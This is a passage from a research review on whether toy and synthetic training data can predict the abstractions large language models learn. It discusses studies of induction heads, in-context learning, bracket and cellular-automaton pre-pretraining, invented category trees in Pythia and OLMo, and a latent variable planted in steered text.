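where αₕ is an exponent drawn at random for each history. The history changes only how steeply the probabilities fall. Token 0 is the most likely next token in every context, token 1 the second most likely, and so on. In English, "San" makes "Francisco" much more likely, but no token in this corpus has that effect on a particular other token.

The word frequencies don't match either. The exponents in the n-gram corpus are typically around 2 and never below 1.2, while the grammar uses 1. At an exponent of 2, the most common token makes up about 61% of the text. The grammar also reorders its word lists for each part of a document, which probably adds burstiness by making different words common in different parts.

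*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that word chains often lack the consistent repeated patterns from which induction heads develop. Experimenters can add such patterns without nesting by including fixed pairs such as "Avada" and "Kedavra".

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition a text needs for induction heads to form. They trained 60 small transformers on chains based on real word pairs, varying how often a word A recurs after an earlier A B (frequency) and how often B then follows it again (reliability). At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed when reliability was at least 30%, but not at 10% or 20%. At a reliability of 10%, the heads never formed, however high the frequency.

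In another experiment with wholly artificial chains, induction heads formed whenever each word affected the next and repetition was frequent and reliable. The shape of the frequency distribution mattered only near the threshold for induction heads to form, where only a Zipfian chain whose words fell into categories produced them.

Nesting is therefore not necessary for induction heads. Rohweder and colleagues claim only that hierarchy is sufficient for the three phenomena, but their comparison doesn't establish this, since repetition in the grammar corpus could have produced the induction heads. A better control would be a word chain with the same frequency and reliability as the grammar corpus, which would also show whether function vectors and the Hydra effect need nesting.

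Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. It assumes that a latent variable influences distant parts of a text, that these parts are independent given the variable, and that each carries some information about it. These assumptions resemble the mediation condition for natural latents and a weak version of the redundancy condition. A document's topic could satisfy them without any nesting. The argument for the Hydra effect also assumes that gradient descent tends to spread a function across several components, which is much of what the argument is meant to explain. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this for transformers in general.

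### Predicting phenomena that nobody has found yet

A toy corpus would be most valuable if researchers could use it to predict things they don't already know about large models. The corpus reproduces three known phenomena, which is some evidence that they can, but the three matches are not independent. Induction heads and function vectors both depend on using earlier text to predict later text, and they appeared at about the same training step. Induction heads also develop in models trained on very different kinds of data, so finding them is only weak evidence that a corpus resembles natural text in other ways.

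Timing is a harder test. Aoyama and colleagues found that for natural text, the number of training steps before induction heads emerge is about

U = e¹³·²⁶ / (B⁰·³⁷ C⁰·⁶²),

where B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With the grammar model's batches of 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, it gives about 920 steps, while the grammar model took about 6,000. Part of this gap may come from vocabulary size, since the formula is based on models with about 50 times as many tokens.

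OLMo is a poor reference for timing because its developers published a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, and Aoyama and colleagues think the model's induction heads had probably formed before the first one. Comparing the models by step is also misleading, because in 6,000 steps the grammar model trains on about 3 billion tokens and OLMo on about 24 billion.

A stronger test would use the grammar model to predict a fourth phenomenon before anyone looks for it in OLMo. Ideally, a toy corpus without nesting would lead to a different prediction. The symmetry theory's prediction about the star maps came closer to this standard.

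### Word statistics and learning from a prompt

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) had already used a toy experiment to test the idea that word statistics shape what transformers learn. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, they studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which the model stores the answer in its weights during training.

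Chan and colleagues' toy world consisted of handwritten characters, each with a fixed label. The network saw eight characters with their labels and had to label a ninth. In bursty sequences, the ninth character's class appeared three times among the eight, so the network could either remember the label or copy it from the context. To find out which it had learned, they tested it on new characters whose labels they assigned at random for each sequence.

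In-context learning increased and in-weights learning declined as the share of bursty sequences rose. The same happened as the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer. The network learned well in both ways only when class frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1. It then memorised common characters and used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned in context from bursty data, so the effect of the data depends on the architecture.

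Later research supports the importance of repetition but complicates the details:

- Chan and colleagues had noticed that some networks lost in-context learning as training continued. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), Singh and colleagues observed the same decline in 2023. An experimenter who stops training early could therefore reach a different verdict from one who continues.
- Zipf's law seems less important for induction heads than it was for combining the two kinds of learning, since Aoyama and colleagues found that it mattered only near the threshold.
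- *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that burstiness helps by bringing related items closer together, so that the network has less context to search.
- In real training text, the link between burstiness and better performance may have another cause. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* points out that burstier sequences may simply contain less distracting material.

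Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on natural text in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024). They looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "rates again in 2015" and "mortality in 2013". They replaced the last token of the second phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. In-context learning accuracy fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

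Removing these parallel phrases did more damage than removing exact repetitions. So repetition within a context does matter, as the toy experiment suggested, but its repeated characters were a narrow example of the repetition in natural text. Chen and colleagues started from trained models, so they showed that models lose the skill without such phrases, but did not test whether models could acquire it without them.

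### Training on brackets or automata before text

Some researchers train language models on toy data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on bracket strings before natural text. Their best results came from k-Shuffle Dyck, a language in which every bracket must close but different kinds may cross, as in ([)]. After about 30 million tokens of brackets, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens in total to predict text as well as an ordinary model (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion).

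Training on random strings made the models worse. Word-chain imitations of the bracket corpus were less useful than the real corpus, but became more useful as the chains took more previous symbols into account. Attention heads that were important for brackets remained important after training on text. Hu and colleagues concluded that the brackets' hierarchical structure had given the models a bias that helps with natural language.

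But data without a grammar can help too. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells, in which a small neural network with random weights determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. Each training sequence follows a new rule, which the transformer has to infer from the context. In models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, training first on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 6% in the main comparisons. The models also reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times faster.

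Training first on the automata worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. After the automaton phase, models had 22 times as many attention heads that match repeated patterns as untrained models. This is further evidence that such heads can form without a grammar.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested both the benefit and the explanation in larger models. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of four kinds of synthetic data on models with 3 billion parameters, compared with models that skipped the first phase. Each effect is averaged over four mixtures of ordinary training data.

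| First phase | Formal grammar? | General benchmarks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | Yes | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Brackets with extra markers | Yes | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Cellular automata | No | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | No | −7.2 | −2.3 |

After 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, the 3-billion-parameter models that had started with brackets were still 1.2 to 1.6 points ahead. At 7 billion parameters, the lead averaged 0.6 points. The evidence for the grammatical explanation was weaker. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested brackets in 12 combinations of model size and training data. In ten of them, the benchmark average improved by more than it fluctuated during training, but the grammar test score did so in only one.

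They suggest instead that useful first-phase data teaches a model to find a specific item far back in a sequence. Two results fit this explanation. Duplicate removal, which failed, requires only a record of which tokens have appeared, and all 12 combinations improved at repeating a list from earlier in the text. But Hu and colleagues also tried a copying task, with strings such as 123123, that made their models worse at natural language even though it requires finding specific earlier items. Retrieval is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

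### Why useful data can come with a wrong verdict

Researchers can show that synthetic data is useful by comparing models trained with and without it, even if they don't know why it helps. A conclusion about abstraction is a claim about the reason, such as that nesting in the data causes a network to form a certain internal structure. Bracket data still helped models seven times as large as the largest that Hu and colleagues had tested, even though the evidence for their explanation did not hold up. Conversely, the five-process world might lead to the right conclusion about factoring in frontier models even if training on it first did not help them.

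In *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026), Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a 300-million-parameter model only on the output of random programs, with a new program for every sequence. They then froze its weights and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. At first it needed eight bits to encode each byte of text, which is no better than guessing. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

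Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's programs can imitate several statistics of natural text, including how slowly the connection between two bytes fades with distance. Random word chains and hidden Markov models failed to match even simpler statistics. But they chose the training settings by how well the resulting model predicted natural language, and these were not the settings that imitated text best. The model's success shows that the programs are good training data, but we can't tell from its prediction scores whether it represents the months, for example, the same way as a model that learned from text.

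## How model size and training change which abstractions are learned

A frontier model is far larger than a toy network and trains for months, while a toy network trains briefly. They differ in size (the number of parameters), data budget (the amount of text about whatever the network is supposed to learn), and training length (the total number of steps, including steps on unrelated text). The learner premise is that the inductive bias behind a toy result persists despite these differences. When researchers vary the three separately, their effects don't all go in the same direction.

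### When a category tree is worth storing

Eight animals can be arranged in a tree with three levels of groups. One group contains all eight, two contain four each, and four contain two each. If each of these seven groups has two properties that all its members share, every animal has six. A learner could store each animal's properties separately, which takes 8 × 6 = 48 entries. Or it could store the tree, which takes 28 entries: 7 × 2 = 14 for the properties and 14 to link each animal or group to the group above it.

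The deeper the tree, the more entries it saves. With D levels of groups, the list has 2D × 2ᴰ entries and the tree has 4(2ᴰ − 1), so the list is roughly D/2 times as long. For ten levels and 1,024 animals, the list has 20,480 entries and the tree has 4,092. The tree also lets a learner make guesses. If it reads about an unfamiliar bone in robins, it can expect sparrows to have that bone too, while a learner with only a list has no reason to.

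Limited capacity should therefore push a network to learn the tree, and this pressure should be weaker in larger networks. If so, experiments on small networks could make abstraction look more natural than it is in large ones. Huh and colleagues suspected instead that networks may favour simple solutions more strongly as they grow.

### An invented tree in Pythia and OLMo

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested models on a tree of exactly this shape. They invented names and properties that no model could have seen before, and used 30 templates to write sentences such as "It is known that bisder chubbles bragely." No sentence mentioned a category, so models could infer the tree only from which names shared which properties.

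They mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of partly trained language models from the Pythia family (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and the OLMo 2 family (1 and 7 billion parameters). For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in every batch contained invented facts. These facts made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens.

For the test, they gave one name an extra property. Bisder and ruper, for example, belong to the same smallest group. The models read that bisder chubbles bragely but never that ruper does. Each of the six names outside this pair also got an extra property of its own, such as "chubbles rourly". Sobotka and colleagues then measured how strongly a model expected each of these properties of ruper. Psychologists call this kind of guess property induction, which has nothing to do with induction heads. The score, called the induction advantage, is

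(1/|F|) Σ_f [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σᵢ log p(Cᵢ | f(E)) ],

where E is the name being tested (ruper), P is the property of its partner, the Cᵢ are the six properties from other groups, and f runs over a set F of 12 sentence templates, ten of which the models had never seen. A score of zero means that the model doesn't favour the partner's property. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that it considers the partner's property about twice as likely as a typical property from another group.

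Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion both generalised along the tree. They gave the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower one to the partner's property, and a much lower one to properties from other groups. When the researchers left out the shared properties, which were the only evidence for the tree, both models gave the partner's property about the same probability as properties from other groups.

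The tree was also visible in the activations. Sobotka and colleagues took each name's activations from a middle or later layer and repeatedly paired the most similar ones. This reproduced the planted tree perfectly in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and almost perfectly in the Pythia model, but it didn't do so before the models had read the invented facts. A perfect match is unlikely to be luck, because although the pairing method always produces a balanced tree, eight names can fill one in 8!/2⁷ = 315 different ways.

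In 2019 Saxe and colleagues showed mathematically that deep networks without nonlinear steps represent two items as more similar the deeper the category they share. Sobotka and colleagues found the same ordering of similarities in transformers that were also learning ordinary English, so the toy theory's result held beyond the simple networks it was derived for.

### More parameters, weaker generalisation

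The three quantities had different effects on how strongly the models generalised, as distinct from whether they generalised at all. The effect kept growing for as long as the models were trained on text stating invented facts about the tree. It was also stronger in models that had first been trained on more unrelated text. Sobotka and colleagues started from checkpoints throughout the original training of the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using the same learning rate for every checkpoint of a model. With a few exceptions, later checkpoints showed a larger induction advantage.

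Larger models, by contrast, had a smaller induction advantage on the same invented text. It fell from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, and from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to the 7-billion one. The decline was clearest between the smallest and largest models.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this is the choice between memorising and compressing, and that it depends on learning speed rather than capacity. A network with 70 million parameters almost certainly has room for 48 facts, but a small model may learn them one by one so slowly that grouping the names reduces its errors faster. The larger Pythia models memorised faster and had a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that fast memorising caused the weak generalisation.

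Learning rate and the amount of training data relative to model size are other possible explanations. Each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, and developers usually give larger models lower rates. At the checkpoint the researchers normally used, each Pythia model had trained on about 105 billion tokens, which is about 1,500 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 37 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. If more training strengthens generalisation, as the checkpoint experiment suggests, it matters whether one measures training in steps or in tokens per parameter.

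Weaker generalisation may not be a mistake. The models were trained on thousands of statements that bisder chubbles bragely, and none that ruper does. Someone who kept reading the same fact about robins, in texts that also discussed sparrows, might reasonably conclude that it was true only of robins. A large model that learns this restriction sooner could still contain the whole tree. Sobotka and colleagues reported recovering the tree from activations in only two models, with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, so the size trend concerns how the models use the categories and doesn't show that the larger ones lack them.

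The result also holds only for a fixed data budget. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and Sobotka and colleagues say that larger models may need proportionally more exposure before they compress. Nobody has measured how much more. Frontier models would group such facts readily if the required exposure grows more slowly than the data budget, but would increasingly store them one by one if it grows faster.

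Earlier training can affect how well a model learns new categories, and the prompt can change which categories it uses. When Sobotka and colleagues regrouped the same names into a second, conflicting tree, models that had learned the first tree learned the second less well than models that hadn't. Most toy networks start from random weights, so they have no earlier categories to interfere with new ones. In another experiment, a handful of examples in the prompt was enough to make 1-billion-parameter models follow a grouping that contradicted the one in their weights.

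### Small networks that seemed unable to generalise

A second experiment from 2026 seems at first to contradict the idea that small networks compress more. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters from scratch on synthetic sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." Here "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. All blickets have the same shape but vary in colour and texture, and the same is true of each of the 31 other kinds of object in the text.

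Children who learn words like these also learn a second-order rule, that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. After seeing one example of a new kind of object, they expect others with that name to share its shape. Cacioli's networks always ranked the right shape above a wrong one for nouns they had trained on. For new nouns they scored 50 to 52%, where chance is 50%, and larger networks did no better.

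The main test can't show what Cacioli concludes from it, that predicting the next word doesn't produce the second-order rule under these conditions. The model had to choose which of two shapes belonged to a noun that had never appeared in training, without being given an example. Even a child who knew the rule perfectly would have to guess. Cacioli shows that an ideal statistical learner can infer from the text that shape is the stable property, but this learner couldn't know the shape of an unknown object either.

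A smaller test did give the networks an example, one sentence about a "zull", after which the right shape's average rank among the candidates improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when Cacioli asked about a different new noun, so the networks had apparently just become more likely to repeat the shape they had read. This is fairer evidence of failure. But the embeddings of the new nouns had never been trained, and the networks' activations for different new nouns were nearly identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.999). When Cacioli substituted the embeddings of familiar nouns, the activations became as distinct as usual. The test therefore can't show whether the networks had learned the rule, because they could hardly distinguish one new noun from another.

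The two studies also used different tasks and training text. Sobotka and colleagues asked models to extend a property from one familiar name to another, after thousands of sentences about both, while Cacioli asked networks to apply a rule about naming to an unfamiliar word. Cacioli's training text had only a few sentence patterns and no ordinary English. In one version, where some kinds of object had a stable texture instead of a stable shape, the networks completed sentences with 98 to 100% accuracy when given the usual sentence pattern, but with only 14 to 24% accuracy when given the noun alone, because they had learned which kind of word fits which slot. Cacioli acknowledges that more varied sentences might have led to a different result, so the failure may be due to the data rather than the size of the networks.

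### What small models fail to keep

A small model may neither memorise nor compress the facts, although the memorise-or-compress argument assumes that it does one or the other. According to *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), the regular way errors fall as models grow already suggests that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one never will, even with unlimited training data.

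The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* explains why larger models learn rare tasks better. While a model is still learning its frequent tasks, training on them changes its weights at every step and overwrites most of what it has just learned about rare ones. Once a large model masters the frequent tasks, they interfere less, but a small model rarely gets that far, so it forgets each rare example and has to start over at the next. To test this, the researchers kept the total number of rare examples constant and varied the gaps between them. With longer gaps, narrow models forgot more of what they had learned, while wide models retained it better.

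Sobotka and colleagues included the invented facts in every batch, so their training had no such gaps. When they tried spreading the facts more thinly, the models failed to memorise even the ones they were trained on. Large models might therefore have the advantage when a category appears only occasionally, as most specialised categories do in natural text. Small models compressed more in this experiment, but its conditions suited them, so the result doesn't show that they form more abstractions in general.

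There is also evidence that larger models share more structure. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model translated the resulting idea of largeness into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

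This is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models had less need to compress. It fits better with the finding that more capable models increasingly agree about which items are near each other. But it compares only two models, and a company's larger and smaller models can differ in training data and training length as well as size. Compression can also save far more here than in a tree with eight names, because almost everything a model learns in one language is useful in the others. One plausible explanation of both results is that large models compress when the shared structure is extensive and using it keeps improving predictions on the training data, and store facts separately when there are only a few dozen of them. No experiment has yet varied model size and tree size together.

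### An effect that reversed at one billion parameters

An effect can look stable over several model sizes and then change. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by adding synthetic snippets of repeated tokens to natural text. A typical snippet was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A second version of the data repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two. Early in training, snippets preceded about half of the natural examples, and this share then fell gradually to zero.

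Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more data, unlike in the experiment with the invented tree. At each size, the models trained with and without snippets used the same amount of computation.

In the two smaller sizes, the snippets moved strong induction heads to earlier layers, by about three layers in the smallest model and two in the next. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger heads. A prediction based on the two smaller sizes would therefore have been wrong for a model only twice as large. The two larger sizes had the same number of layers and differed only in width. One explanation Sabry and Belz suggest is that wider models spread copying over more heads, so that no single head stands out.

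The snippets never clearly improved what the models could do. On 14 standard benchmarks, average scores with and without them differed by less than one percentage point at every model size. On 19 simple tasks learned from examples in the prompt, the smaller models did about equally well with and without snippets, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained on natural text did clearly better. On one task, writing a word in capitals, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 33 to 39% for the others.

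Removing the strongest induction heads showed that the models also relied on them to different degrees. At 1 billion parameters, the average score on the 19 tasks fell by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 8.7 to 14.5% in the others. These figures are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%. But the relative loss was largest for natural text at all three sizes. The snippets had made induction heads easier to find in the small models without making them more important. A toy experiment that checks only whether a structure is present could miss this difference, and so could the same check on a large model.

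The models trained with snippets were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Some of the gap may have arisen because the snippets replaced natural text in the training data.

### Preferences that persist across sizes

Other tendencies look much more stable. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer prefers the simplest explanation that fits its prompt. The researchers trained networks on two kinds of random sequence. In an order-1 chain, the next symbol depends only on the one before it, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores the two earlier symbols, so a network could treat all sequences as order-3.

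The networks didn't. Given a new order-1 sequence, they used only the statistics of neighbouring pairs, and given an order-3 sequence, they used the longer patterns. Deora and colleagues explain this by the rules of probability. For a sequence X of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the probability of the sequence under order s is approximately

log P(X | s) ≈ fit − [Vˢ(V − 1)/2] log T,

where the fit measures how well the best chain of that order accounts for the sequence. The second term is a penalty for the number of probabilities that one has to estimate. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has six free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalties are about 17 and 154. If both chains fit equally well, the simpler one is therefore more probable by a factor of roughly e¹³⁷. If the sequence really is order-3, the advantage in fit grows in proportion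 to T and soon outweighs the penalty, which grows only with its logarithm.

The preference held as Deora and colleagues made the transformers wider and deeper, and larger ones learned it in fewer steps. The narrowest network in one series learned the order-1 statistics but never the order-3 ones. Recurrent networks needed much more capacity to show the same behaviour. GPT-4, a far larger model from 2023, behaved similarly on a different problem, in which it received labelled strings of five to seven bits. When the labels fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", it mostly followed the first, simpler rule. It switched to the majority rule when only that one fitted.

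When Deora and colleagues trained networks only on order-3 chains, the networks did not use the simpler statistics for order-1 sequences. The preference for simpler statistics therefore came from the mixture of training data, in which simple sequences were common and recognising them improved predictions. Any network large enough to predict that mixture well should develop the same preference. The learner premise is harder to satisfy when two solutions predict the training data equally well and only the network's own bias decides between them, as with the independent processes in the factoring experiment. Finding that a preference produced by the data stays the same across networks is therefore weak evidence that a preference produced by the network's bias will also stay the same.

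*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covers the widest range of model sizes of these studies, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It includes 1,418 checkpoints, some from two designs that aren't transformers. For tens of thousands of words in natural sentences, Michaelov and colleagues compared the probability each model gave the word with simple statistics of the model's training text.

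All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first resembled the overall frequencies of words, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. Three measures together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions: word frequency, the frequency of sequences of up to five words, and similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence. Trott found a similar regularity inside the network, where previous-token heads appear at about the same time in four sizes of Pythia.

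These phases are good evidence that small and large models learn simple statistics in the same order. But larger models moved further away from the simplest statistics later in training. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models have to keep relying on these statistics, while large ones can go on to learn more complex relations between words. Toy experiments study abstractions such as hidden variables and category trees, which are more likely to be learned in this later period, when small and large models begin to differ.

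### Abstractions that peak before training ends

Training length matters within a single network too, because an abstraction can appear and then partly disappear. Researchers have worked this out mathematically for one property, whether a network represents a concept the same way in different contexts. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. The difference between its average activations for red squares and red circles is a direction for shape, and the same calculation for blue squares and circles gives another. If the two directions are parallel, a simple classifier trained on red examples to tell squares from circles will also tend to work on blue ones.

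*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses "abstraction" to mean the cosine similarity between the shape directions for the two colours. Neuroscientists also call this parallelism, which is a better name here because this similarity is only one possible property of an abstraction. A parallelism of 1 means the shape direction is the same for both colours.

In an earlier theoretical paper, *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) prove that if a task depends directly on certain latent variables, a network represents them in this way, with perfect consistency, at every global minimum. A global minimum is a setting of the weights that does the task as well as possible. The theorem covers ReLU networks, among others, but it doesn't describe how training proceeds or where it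 stops.

Yang and colleagues followed the route. When they trained an image-recognition network on pictures of coloured shapes, its parallelism rose, fell again and levelled off well below 1. They explain this with a simplified network without nonlinear steps, in which two patterns compete. The signal is the difference between squares and circles that is common to both colours. The noise is the part of the difference that depends on colour. If λ_S and λ_N are the strengths of these patterns in the network's activations, the parallelism is

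α = (1 − λ_N/λ_S) / (1 + λ_N/λ_S).

Each pattern at first grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets, which are the outputs the network is supposed to produce. The signal is usually stronger in the data, so it pulls ahead and α rises towards 1. Once a pattern is strong, its growth slows to roughly the square root of the training time. The signal reaches this stage first, the noise partly catches up, and α falls. In the end it approaches

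α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y are the ratios of noise to signal in the inputs and the targets. If the targets are clean labels for shape and colour, ν_y is zero and the parallelism ends at 1, as in the earlier theory. If both ratios are one half, it ends at only 0.33. Next-token prediction doesn't provide clean labels, because many different words can follow the same text, so the noisy case may be closer to how language models learn.

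The peak parallelism depends on the weights at the start of training. Suppose again that both ratios are one half, and that signal and noise start at equal strength. If that strength is 0.0001 in the theory's units, parallelism peaks at about 0.996; if it is 0.1, the peak is about 0.65. Parallelism ends at 0.33 in both cases. The smaller the starting weights, the longer the network stays near the peak, and Yang and colleagues point out that nearly perfect parallelism can look permanent over any fixed training run.

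This is a serious problem for conclusions from toy experiments. An experimenter who stops training during the peak would report a consistent concept that further training weakens, much as one who stopped the noisy factoring runs early would have reported a purely factored representation. A toy result should therefore include the whole training curve, and ideally some evidence that it has levelled off.

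Depth is also part of model size. In the simplified theory, the last layer's final parallelism lies between that of the inputs and the targets, and adding layers moves it closer to the targets. If the inputs have a parallelism of 0.2 and the targets 0.8, the last layer ends at 0.57 with one hidden layer, 0.75 with six and 0.79 with 30. A deeper model would therefore represent concepts more consistently, provided that its targets have higher parallelism than its inputs. The theory makes no such prediction for models that differ only in width, so the claim that "larger models abstract more" is too vague to test without specifying how the models are larger.

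Yang and colleagues confirmed the predicted effects of starting weights and depth in small image-recognition networks, using 20 random seeds for each setting. In their theory of ReLU networks, even clean labels don't guarantee a parallelism of 1 if the inputs are noisy enough. They also tested parts of the theory on fully trained models, including Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model. As they had predicted, removing a nonlinear step in one layer made the directions more parallel for all 18 pairs of languages they tested. That test covers what a nonlinear step does to activations, but nobody has tracked the predicted rise and fall through the training of a large language model.

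### The distance to frontier models

The largest model with an invented tree had 7 billion parameters, and the largest in the study of behavioural phases had 12 billion. Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but Mistral Large 2, the open model with a map of the sky, has 123 billion parameters, and some open models have about a trillion, although they use only some of those for each token. Sobotka and colleagues measured the size trend over a factor of 100, from the smallest Pythia model to the largest OLMo 2. Applying it to a model with a trillion parameters would mean extending it by another factor of about 140, and Sabry and Belz saw an effect reverse when a model only doubled in size.

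The experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to the frontier, but neither separates the effect of model size from that of data or training length. To find out which of the three matters, researchers could add the same invented tree to the training data of several large models, varying both model size and how often the facts appear. That would also show whether larger models need more exposure before they group the facts, or continue to store them one by one however often the facts appear.

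## Experiments that plant known structure in realistic data

Sobotka and colleagues ran a semi-synthetic experiment. Most of the training text was ordinary English, but they had invented the category tree themselves, so they had a right answer to check their models against.

Statisticians call such a data set a plasmode, which *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets* defines as a data set derived from real data for which some truth is known. For example, a researcher comparing ways to diagnose a disease could take real gene measurements and make up the rule that decides who is ill. The measurements keep their natural correlations, and the researcher knows the rule.

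In *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation*, Stolte, Schreck and colleagues (2025) tested how well Plasmodes work for ranking classification methods. With Plasmodes, researchers don't have to guess how the measurements are distributed, but they still have to guess the rule that generates the outcomes. A wrong guess made both the estimated performance and the ranking less accurate. Planting a latent variable in text has the same weakness, because the variable can be unrealistic even when the text is realistic.

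### A hidden ring in ordinary-looking text

Nobody can write down all the latent variables behind English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea instead had a language model generate the English and added just one latent variable to it. Jerpelea wanted to find out whether belief states, which Shai and colleagues had found in networks trained on artificial symbols, also form when the latent variable only weakly influences the text.

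The language model, or teacher, was Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea steered it as it wrote by adding directions to its activations to make some words more likely. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Jerpelea chose eight that were nearly at right angles to each other, didn't occur together in natural text and changed the teacher's word choice. Their meanings didn't matter, and directions that were harder for a reader to spot were preferable.

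Exactly one of the eight directions was active at each token. A Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one, determined which. The chain's eight states formed a ring. At each token, the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 and moved to each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.025, so it spent about 20 tokens in a state on average. Jerpelea sampled the whole path before the teacher started generating text. The eight directions were chosen to be unrelated, so the ring existed only in the order in which they became active.

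The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, about 102 million tokens in all. A student transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text, starting from random weights and with no access to the teacher or the path.

Two papers gave reason to expect that steering would leave a trace in the text. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt fine-tuned models on seemingly innocuous data from a steered teacher, and the models acquired the steering direction itself. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that student models learn the direction even when their answers don't show the trait it represents.

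### What an ideal reader could know

To judge the student, Jerpelea calculated the best possible belief about the hidden state at every token. The calculation describes an "optimal observer", who knows the chain's probabilities and also knows how likely the teacher is to write any given token in each state. The observer's belief that state j is active at token t is

bₜ(j) ∝ Pⱼ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) Tᵢⱼ,

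where Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and Pⱼ is the probability that the teacher, steered towards state j, writes the token xₜ after the text so far. This is the same update as in Mess3, except that a language model now supplies the token probabilities.

Suppose the observer is certain that state 3 was active at the last token. Before seeing the next token, it gives state 3 a probability of 95% and states 2 and 4 a probability of 2.5% each. If the next token is twice as likely in state 4 as in the other two, the observer's belief in state 4 rises to 0.05/1.025, or 4.9%. A single token is therefore weak evidence, and even the optimal observer identifies the right state only 76.2% of the time.

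The formula requires each token to depend only on the visible text and the current state. Language models normally store and reuse intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these would have retained the effects of earlier steering, so Jerpelea recomputed these results from the plain text at every token.

Jerpelea also trained two control students. One learned from text that the same teacher wrote without steering. The other learned from text steered with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying in a state, but when the chain moved, it was equally likely to jump to any of the other seven states. To read out beliefs, Jerpelea fitted a linear map from each student's activations to the optimal observer's beliefs, using 4,000 documents from the ring corpus, and tested it on 1,000 others.

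| Student's training text | R² with the ideal belief | Right state identified |
|---|---|---|
| Steered around the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Steered with uniform jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| Not steered | Low | Above chance (12.5%) |

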